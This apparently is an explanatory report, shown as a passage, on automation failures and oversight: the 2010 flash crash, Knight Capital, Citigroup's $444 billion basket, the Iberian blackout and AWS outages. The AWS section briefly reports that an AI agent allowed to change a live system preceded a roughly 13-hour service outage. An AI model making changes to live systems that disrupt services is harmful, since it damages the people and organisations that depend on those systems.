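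The article puts more weight on capacity. Market makers and high-frequency traders together held at most 6,000 contracts, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues relate this to a theoretical model in which staying in the market all day is costly, so market makers keep less capacity than a sudden large sale would need. The price then has to drop far enough to pay them for taking on more risk, so a crash can occur without bad news. The finding gives the official account only limited support because the two are not independent. The staff who wrote the official account based part of it on an early version of this research, and everyone who wrote the article had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it.

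Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, look at the links between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy E-minis from a large seller and sell the equivalent elsewhere, which gives the seller access to buyers across the whole stock market. If the arbitrageurs stop, only the buyers in the E-mini market are left, and the same sale moves the price much further, which can be extremely expensive for the seller. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the research reports that share prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

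The timing fits their explanation well, but they call the evidence "suggestive". Arbitrageurs may have stopped because they no longer trusted the prices, in which case the broken links were partly a result of the same turmoil. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, also found that measures of how widely trading was scattered across exchanges helped to explain the extreme price moves, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one method.

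In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see heavy selling and lower their prices. The authorities alleged that on 6 May Sarao had used a program to keep up to about $200 million of such orders in the market, and that these had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

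His guilty plea established that he had broken the law but did not settle whether he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days, and no crash had followed. His program had been running for over two hours that day, and by the authorities' own account he switched it off at about 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have made other traders more nervous, but it is hard to see how they could have been the main cause.

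The evidence fits a large sale that met too few buyers better than it fits any single culprit. It is still unclear how much of the shortage of buyers came from limited capacity, broken links between markets or fear. The crash also differed from the failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, which each came from errors inside a single trading firm.

### Price bands and circuit breakers

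A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far. The US had a market-wide one in 2010, but it triggered only if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 10 per cent, and after 14:30 even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading. On 6 May the Dow was down at most about 9 per cent.

The first new rule came within weeks of the crash. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) described a six-month trial in which exchanges halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. About 30 of the index's shares had fallen that fast on 6 May. Regulators later banned stub quotes far from the market price and set clearer rules for cancelling trades.

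From April 2013, price bands replaced the single-share halts. They prevent trades outside a range around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the range is 5 per cent either way during most of the day, so a share averaging $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Orders can therefore no longer avoid the pause by going to another exchange, as they avoided New York's safeguard in 2010.

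The market-wide circuit breaker also changed. Before 15:25, it now stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The index was down 8.58 per cent at its low on 6 May 2010, according to the SEC's preliminary figures, so today's rule would have halted the market at around 14:45.

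On 24 August 2015, shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. Under the price bands introduced after the flash crash, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs). The bands prevented one-cent trades, but some ETFs still sold for much less than the shares they held were worth. The many separate pauses made it hard for market makers to price the funds, and regulators and exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

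The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but on the first three days the S&P 500 closed down by more than the 7 per cent that had triggered the halt. Investors were reacting to real news, which a pause could not change, so the further falls do not show that the breaker failed. For the same reason, those days are weak evidence of how it would handle a sudden fall that had no such cause. In April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the index lost about 6 per cent in one day, which was not enough to trigger a halt.

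On 3 June 2024 a technical problem with the price bands, in the shared system that sends them to every exchange, paused trading in dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to have lost over 99 per cent of their value. The operators restored an earlier version of the software, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken trades.

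## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022: warnings that did not stop the orders

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Both firms' systems produced warnings before the first unwanted trade, but the orders still went out.

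### Old code on the eighth server

The most detailed account of Knight's failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The fault was in SMARS, the program that took "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm, split them into smaller "child" orders, and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anything had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

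In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace the old Power Peg code and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but Power Peg on any server with the old code. Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

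### Forty-five minutes at Knight

At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The error was a reason to investigate, because Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

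After the opening, seven of the eight servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for each of the 212 parent orders it received, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

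At the opening, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up on a monitoring tool called PMON. The tool did not display account limits or send alerts, so staff had to know a limit to recognise that Knight had passed it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted trades were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

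Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they undid the recent change, a common response to a sudden fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left only the old code on those servers, so further parent orders activated Power Peg there too.

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders, but nobody at the firm managed to stop them for more than half an hour. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), the New York Stock Exchange called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut the firm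 off. That account relies on unnamed sources, and the SEC's order does not mention the calls.

Stopping would also have had a downside. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out that Knight, as a market maker, had to stay in the market unless it had a major error. The SEC did not report that anyone at Knight hesitated for this reason.

### A basket worth $444 billion

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) largely agree on what happened.

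The trader wanted to hedge part of a client's trade by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader used the order-entry system directly. It had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders totaling about $444 billion, for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

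To confirm the size, the trader checked a figure that should have been the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The trader saw −58,000,000, took it for the expected value and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, stated only that the total could not be found. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" rather than "Cancel all" without scrolling down. A final box displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

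| Step | What happened | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders, each above $2 billion or 200 million shares | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warning list | Trader overrode the soft blocks | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader clicked "OK" | None | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | System rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
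| During trading | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the basket, but the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement did not stop any of it. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the rest of the day, which also limited the damage. It sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

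### Who was watching at Citigroup

Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched it was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually monitored outside clients' orders. That desk did not pass the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, although the alerts on their own system could be traced to a single trader.

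A second team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the replacement desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's entry in another system. The trader expected a positive exposure of $1.075 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader returned to the order-entry system and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

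The Citigroup trader could have canceled the orders at any time, and did so within about three and a half minutes of noticing the problem. Most of the delay came from the trader not knowing about it. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions at the opening, but they had no clear diagnosis and no instructions on when to disconnect.

### What hard blocks and warnings cost

Unlike a hard block, a warning works only if someone reads and believes it, and Citigroup's traders had learned to expect this one. In November 2020 a trader closed the same pop-up without recognising a real fault. The trader explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits, which fits the pattern of alert fatigue. An internal audit in August 2020 had also found that managers were not checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate, so Citigroup had little way of telling useful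 warnings from routine ones.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 its limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled all of the London orders. The limit was almost 70 times the intended sale, so it would block few ordinary baskets, but it would also let smaller errors through. If the trader had used the right field but typed an extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and its 349 orders would have averaged less than $2 million each. The hard blocks on order value would not have stopped them, so the main protection would have been the $100 million soft block.

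Tighter limits catch more errors but refuse more legitimate orders. Neither UK regulator published a count of those refusals, but an earlier change at Citigroup gives some idea of the problem. One of the bank's controls suspended an order once the share's price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. They did not review it again until after the 2022 error, in which the 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

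In May 2018, a client moving its holdings from another bank asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase and resubmitted part of it with no price limit, but noticed only after trading closed that the exchange had rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase raised the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The original orders were legitimate, but at one and a half times the share's average daily volume, they would have triggered the block that Citigroup added to this type of trading in 2022, which was set at 95 per cent of that volume.

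Blocks can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup turned off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug also disabled other controls, including one against repeated orders. In May its router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The disabled control could not send an alert, so it was the exchange that noticed the problem. Citigroup's staff stopped the router 18 minutes later, after it had generated more than a million orders.

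Some automatic checks avoid the trade-off because they do not depend on a size limit. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A working router should never buy or sell more shares than its parent order requires, so blocking the excess would have stopped Power Peg early and rejected few, if any, legitimate orders.

### Rules and their enforcement

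Before Knight's failure, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. PMON did not meet this requirement because it could not block orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

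European rules require limits on order prices, values and volumes, and on the number of messages a firm sends. They also require a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and throttles that disable a program after a set number of repeated actions until a designated person turns it back on. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary of guidance from February 2026, says that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. ESMA based the guidance partly on a 2024 review of trading controls. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that the review followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, where Citigroup had sold some of its shares.

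It is easier to verify that a firm has a control than that the control will work. ESMA's review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their implementation and governance were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more positive, finding that all ten trading firms in its sample had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them. The FCA started from the firms' own assessments, then requested data and met with the firms. This follow-up matters because Knight had concluded in its own 2011 assessment that it complied with the US rule. Knight had listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

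### How much human error explains

The law firm Foot Anstey blamed the trader in the title of its article, *Citigroup issued with £61M fine for human error*, although the text says that regulators fined Citigroup for failures in its systems and controls. The title has some basis, because the $444 billion basket would not have existed without the trader's slip, and the trader accepted a final total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Similarly, Power Peg would not have started that morning if Knight's technician had updated the eighth server.

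But the same mistake on Citigroup's New York desk would have led to the basket being cancelled. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore calls the input mistake only the "immediate cause". At Knight, the missed server was dangerous because of decisions that other people had made in 2003, 2005 and 2012. The label "human error" could cover those decisions too, but it could also cover the decisions behind almost any software failure, and it gives little guidance on what to change.

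Both firms had also received earlier warnings. In October 2011 Knight accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to Citigroup and other firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

The regulators' documents establish breaches by the firms, so they focus on controls and cover the trader's and technician's conduct in less detail. Regardless of that focus, it is a fact that Citigroup had no basket limit in London at the time of the error. It added the $4 billion limit there on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error and nine years after New York first had one.

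## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025: manual voltage control against automatic disconnection

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Portugal's grid was fully restored by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage. In the 2003 blackout, voltage fell as lines became overloaded, whereas in Spain the lines were lightly loaded and the voltage rose until generators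 disconnected themselves.

### Reactive power and voltage

The current in a European grid completes 50 cycles a second. Twice in each cycle, a coil stores energy in its magnetic field and gives it back, and a capacitor does the same with its electric field. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy. It does no useful work on average, but it strongly affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage around them, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far without large voltage differences along the way, so each area needs its own equipment to control it.

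A transmission line absorbs reactive power like a coil and produces it like a capacitor. The amount it produces depends on its voltage and hardly changes during the day. The amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current, so if the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter. A lightly loaded line can therefore produce more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage, so grid operators often switch some lines off at night.

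Conventional power stations have rotating generators whose regulators adjust reactive power continuously as the voltage changes. Grid operators also use shunt reactors, large coils that they switch on or off in blocks. Wind and solar plants connect through inverters, electronic devices that can also adjust reactive power. But Spain's rules required these plants to run at a fixed power factor, keeping reactive power in a constant ratio to the useful power they generated.

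At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a solar plant generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), whatever the voltage. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 MVAr, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high. If the plant disconnects, it absorbs nothing. The lines that carried its power also carry less and absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage further.

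### Half an hour of oscillations

Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 per cent of Spain's generation that morning, much of it in the south-west. Few of the conventional plants that could regulate voltage were in that area. Voltages had begun to vary noticeably by 10:30 but mostly stayed within limits.

At 12:03, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal began a five-minute oscillation of about 0.63 cycles a second. Investigators traced it to the controls of a single inverter-based plant. A slower oscillation, of a kind engineers knew well, followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations with measures from a common protocol.

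| Measure | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | Strengthen the network | Each line carried less current, so the voltage rose |
| Reduce exports to France | Ease flows between the two areas | Lines across Spain carried less current |
| Disconnect some shunt reactors | Raise the voltage, which had dipped, and improve damping | The grid lost equipment that absorbed reactive power |
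| Hold the direct-current link to France at constant power | Reduce the oscillation | The link kept exporting after Spain began to lose generation |

The measures stopped the oscillations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that by 12:32 the voltages on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network had settled below 420 kV, well under Spain's limit of 435 kV. But the measures had also reduced some of the operators' protection against another kind of instability. The operators were also connecting reactors by hand, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32. At that point about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service, and the rest was available but switched off.

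### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW |
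| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected, and the Iberian grid was on its own and collapsing |

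The first event in this sequence was a 500 MW reduction in output rather than a disconnection. Plants may lower their output quickly when their schedules or market prices change, and Spain did not limit how fast those with a fixed power factor could do so. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the reduction removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption, assuming a power factor of 0.98. The disconnection of the Granada transformer removed 165 MVAr, although the transformer had been carrying less than 500 MW of generation.

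Net demand rose partly because high voltage caused the inverters on rooftop solar panels to switch off, so the houses drew their power from the grid instead. Neither Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, nor the local network companies could observe most of these systems, and investigators still cannot account for the 208 MW that smaller plants lost.

The three large disconnections came to 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of Spain's load. The loss lowered the grid's frequency, which set off automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal. The schemes worked as designed, but the customers they cut off had been absorbing reactive power, and the lines serving them now carried less load, so the voltage rose again. Load shedding might have stopped the cascade in Ohio, but in Spain it made the high voltage worse. It probably did not decide the outcome, though. Bialek notes that the investigation found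 a blackout would have happened without it, and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* quotes Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, placing the point of no return at 12:33:18, a second before the shedding began.

### Relays faster than people

Protective relays can disconnect a plant in a fraction of a second. Switching on shunt reactors took much longer, because operators had to notice the voltage rise and decide which reactors to use. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage in that time. Examples include generators with working regulators and STATCOMs, which are electronic devices that can change their reactive power within a few hundred milliseconds.

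Some automatic equipment was also slow. Transformers that adjust voltage mechanically are set to respond after a delay, and only to larger deviations, to reduce wear. Bialek points out that about half of France's shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly, whereas Spain's could not.

According to pv magazine, operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. Transmission voltages gave them little warning either, staying below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time all three large disconnections had taken place. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV.

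One reason plants could disconnect at these voltages is that relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the local network behind it, where it may be higher than on the transmission line outside. Some relays were also set below the limits that the rules required, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief rise to pass. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the 928 MW group, partly because owners had kept no fault records.

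Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even correct settings left little margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid is at 430 kV and that three plants each absorb enough reactive power to lower the voltage at the others by 4 kV. Their relays disconnect them at 431, 435 and 438 kV, so only the first plant breaks a rule that requires plants to stay connected below 435 kV. If the voltage rises by 1 kV, the first plant disconnects. This raises the voltage at the other two to 435 kV and disconnects the second, which raises the voltage at the third to 439 kV and disconnects it too.

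A small disturbance raises the voltage by 1 kV, to 431 kV. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 435 kV and causes the second to disconnect. The voltage then reaches 439 kV and the third disconnects. If the first relay had been set to 435 kV, no plant would have disconnected. But if the grid had started at 434 kV, the same disturbance would have set off the cascade even with every relay set correctly.

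A device could stop the sequence if it absorbed enough reactive power after the first disconnection and before the second relay acted. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) uses this approach to calculate how much fast reserve a grid needs, by location and response time. A large reserve may be of no use if it is in the wrong region or arrives a few seconds late.

This makes it hard to say what automatic reactors would have achieved on 28 April. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but this does not establish that Spain's idle reactors were in the right places or that automatic switching would have connected enough of them in time. In presenting its own findings, Red Eléctrica (2025) made the reasonable point that reactors are static equipment and cannot replace generators that respond continuously. But the voltage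 began rising almost a minute before the Granada disconnection, which is a long time for an automatic switch.

People had more useful opportunities before that minute began. An assessment by EPRI, a US electricity research institute, describes persistent high voltage in Spain before the blackout, with repeated breaches of limits and frequent disconnections of generation and demand. The evening before the blackout, one of the conventional plants due to help control voltage became unavailable. According to Strategic Energy, the Spanish government's report listed ten scheduled units, one of which dropped out and was not replaced. Bialek counts ten that were still available and adds that operators called on another plant that day, which had not connected by 12:33. By either count, Spain had less continuous voltage control than it had planned.

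### Who was responsible

The panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. Its diagram of the causes includes the manually operated reactors, the fixed power factor of renewable plants, weak voltage control by conventional generators, protection settings, and the narrow gap between Spain's voltage limit and the level at which plants could disconnect. The panel left legal responsibility for national authorities to determine.

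In a statement issued that day, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail" and that the panel behind the same report had found no conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout. It blamed the oscillations, conventional generators that had not absorbed enough reactive power, and at least nine incorrect disconnections. It argued that these disconnections amounted to at least "N-9", far more than the single loss covered by the N-1 criterion.

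The N-9 argument is weaker than it sounds. Planning for one loss at a time makes sense when failures are independent, but these plants were all responding to the same rising voltage, and each disconnection made the next more likely. The losses were closer to a common-mode failure than to nine independent ones. Plants that disconnected below the required limits broke the rules, and Red Eléctrica could not have known every relay setting. But the report does not assign liability, so it cannot be used to clear anyone, and the reactors that the panel listed among the causes were under Red Eléctrica's control.

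The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. Their trade association, aelēc, commissioned a study from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC. Strategic Energy reports that the study attributed the blackout mainly to too little capacity to absorb reactive power and to Red Eléctrica's poor management of the system. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, since the alternative is that their own plants did not deliver what the rules required.

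According to the panel's briefing, conventional plants had to match their reference value for at least 75 per cent of the time, and some did not. Bialek and pv magazine both write instead that the plants supplied less than 75 per cent of the reactive power requested. How badly the plants performed is less clear than these accounts suggest, because a plant could meet the time-based rule and still respond poorly in the critical minute. The rule did not specify how quickly plants had to react, and they faced no penalty for breaking it. Red Eléctrica says that in simulations by panel members from outside the company, there was no blackout when these plants absorbed more reactive power. This supports its complaint about the generators, but would also be consistent with the generating companies' argument that the system needed more capacity.

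The panel's membership may have affected how its findings were received. Its experts, one of them from Red Eléctrica, came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and the generating companies had no seats. However, experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, and several of the causes it listed were matters for Red Eléctrica or the Spanish regulator.

Much of the public argument was about renewable energy. Wind and solar plants were involved in most of the recorded disconnections, but Portugal had similar plants and no voltage problem until Spain's collapse reached it. Portugal required such plants above 1 MW to help control voltage. Bialek blames Spain for not adapting its grid operation as renewables grew. Many people also blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes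 the final report's finding that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have kept Iberia synchronized with Europe.

In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law and against the large generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. It had not announced any results by August 2026, when Bialek published his paper.

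### What Spain has changed

According to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, Spain revised its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage. Red Eléctrica began authorising plants to do so that October, and Spain adopted further rules in 2026. Inverters at these plants absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, instead of tying it to their own output. This addresses the cause of the feedback, but only at plants that have made the change and have spare capacity at the time.

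The panel's recommendations go further. Those that most directly concern automation and operators are:

- Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Control rooms should have a live view of the reactive power still available, with alarms set for rapid voltage changes.
- Grid operators should check that relay settings match the system's needs, and investigate unexpected disconnections even on ordinary days.
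- Emergency schemes should respond to fast voltage rises as well as falling frequency, and should avoid cutting off solar generation along with customers.
- Grid operators, local network companies and power producers should hold regular joint drills.

The panel also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as most of Europe does. This would widen every plant's margin without requiring anyone to react faster.

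Automatic reactor switching needs careful design, because a controller that followed each voltage swing during the oscillations might have switched reactors in and out to no purpose. A delay would prevent that but would use up some of the time available in a cascade. Live displays and drills can help operators notice a shrinking reserve at 12:25, or call in another power station the evening before, but they would not make manual switching fast enough for the final seconds, which need the reliable automatic response that Bainbridge recommended.

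The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. Red Eléctrica says Spain has already carried out many of them or is doing so, and that it will study whether the others are feasible. Relay settings may be the hardest to verify, because the relays have many owners and a wrong setting can go unnoticed until the voltage rises. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that generators' reactive power had also fallen short of expectations on earlier occasions, without leading to a collapse.

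## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026: conventional automation and AI tools that change live systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents servers, storage and databases to other organisations. In October 2025 a fault in its conventional automation disrupted banks, airlines and government websites for much of a day. Two months later, AWS engineers let an AI agent change a live system. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task. One small AWS service then stopped working, reportedly for 13 hours. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business reviewed a series of outages on its website, at least one of which involved an AI tool.

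### Cloud regions and DNS

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and a cloud region counts as infrastructure because other critical services run on it. InfoQ (2025) describes Northern Virginia, which AWS calls us-east-1, as the most popular. A failure there can affect organisations that have little else in common. Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, a Greek article relaying CNBC's coverage of the October 2025 outage, lists Lloyds Banking Group and UK government websites among those affected. Some United and Delta passengers could not find their bookings or check in. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a power failure in Google's London region affected banks, courts and hospitals in October 2026.

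The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names that people and programs use for computers into numeric addresses. If DNS has no address for a database, programs cannot open new connections to it, even if the database itself is working. Computers store DNS answers for a short time to avoid repeated lookups, so a corrected record takes a while to reach all of them.

### An empty address record

The October outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to store data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the database has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change as equipment fails or AWS adds capacity. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that assigns addresses to each of DynamoDB's names. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different parts of the region and apply the plans. AWS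 used three so that updates would continue if one failed.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The fault developed as follows:

1. The slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began updating the records, but it had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every record.
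3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
4. The faster Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the main record lost all its addresses.

This was a race condition, like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003. It left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The extra Enactors were a safeguard, but the race could not have happened with only one. This fits Perrow's point that safety devices add interactions, although a single Enactor would have left AWS with no backup.

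Clean-up programs are risky because they are built to delete things. In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, an internet services company, wrongly treated an empty value as an instruction to withdraw every network route of a certain type. Haranas reports that the program had withdrawn about 1,100 routes before engineers stopped it.

### Twelve hours of overload

Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours more.

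| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48, 19 October | DynamoDB's main record loses its addresses |
| 00:38, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that engineers need for the recovery |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the DNS records, and the system that manages physical servers starts to recover but becomes overloaded |
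| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system |
| 05:28 | Customers can start some new servers again, but network settings soon fall behind |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic response to failed health checks |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Starting new servers works normally, without limits |
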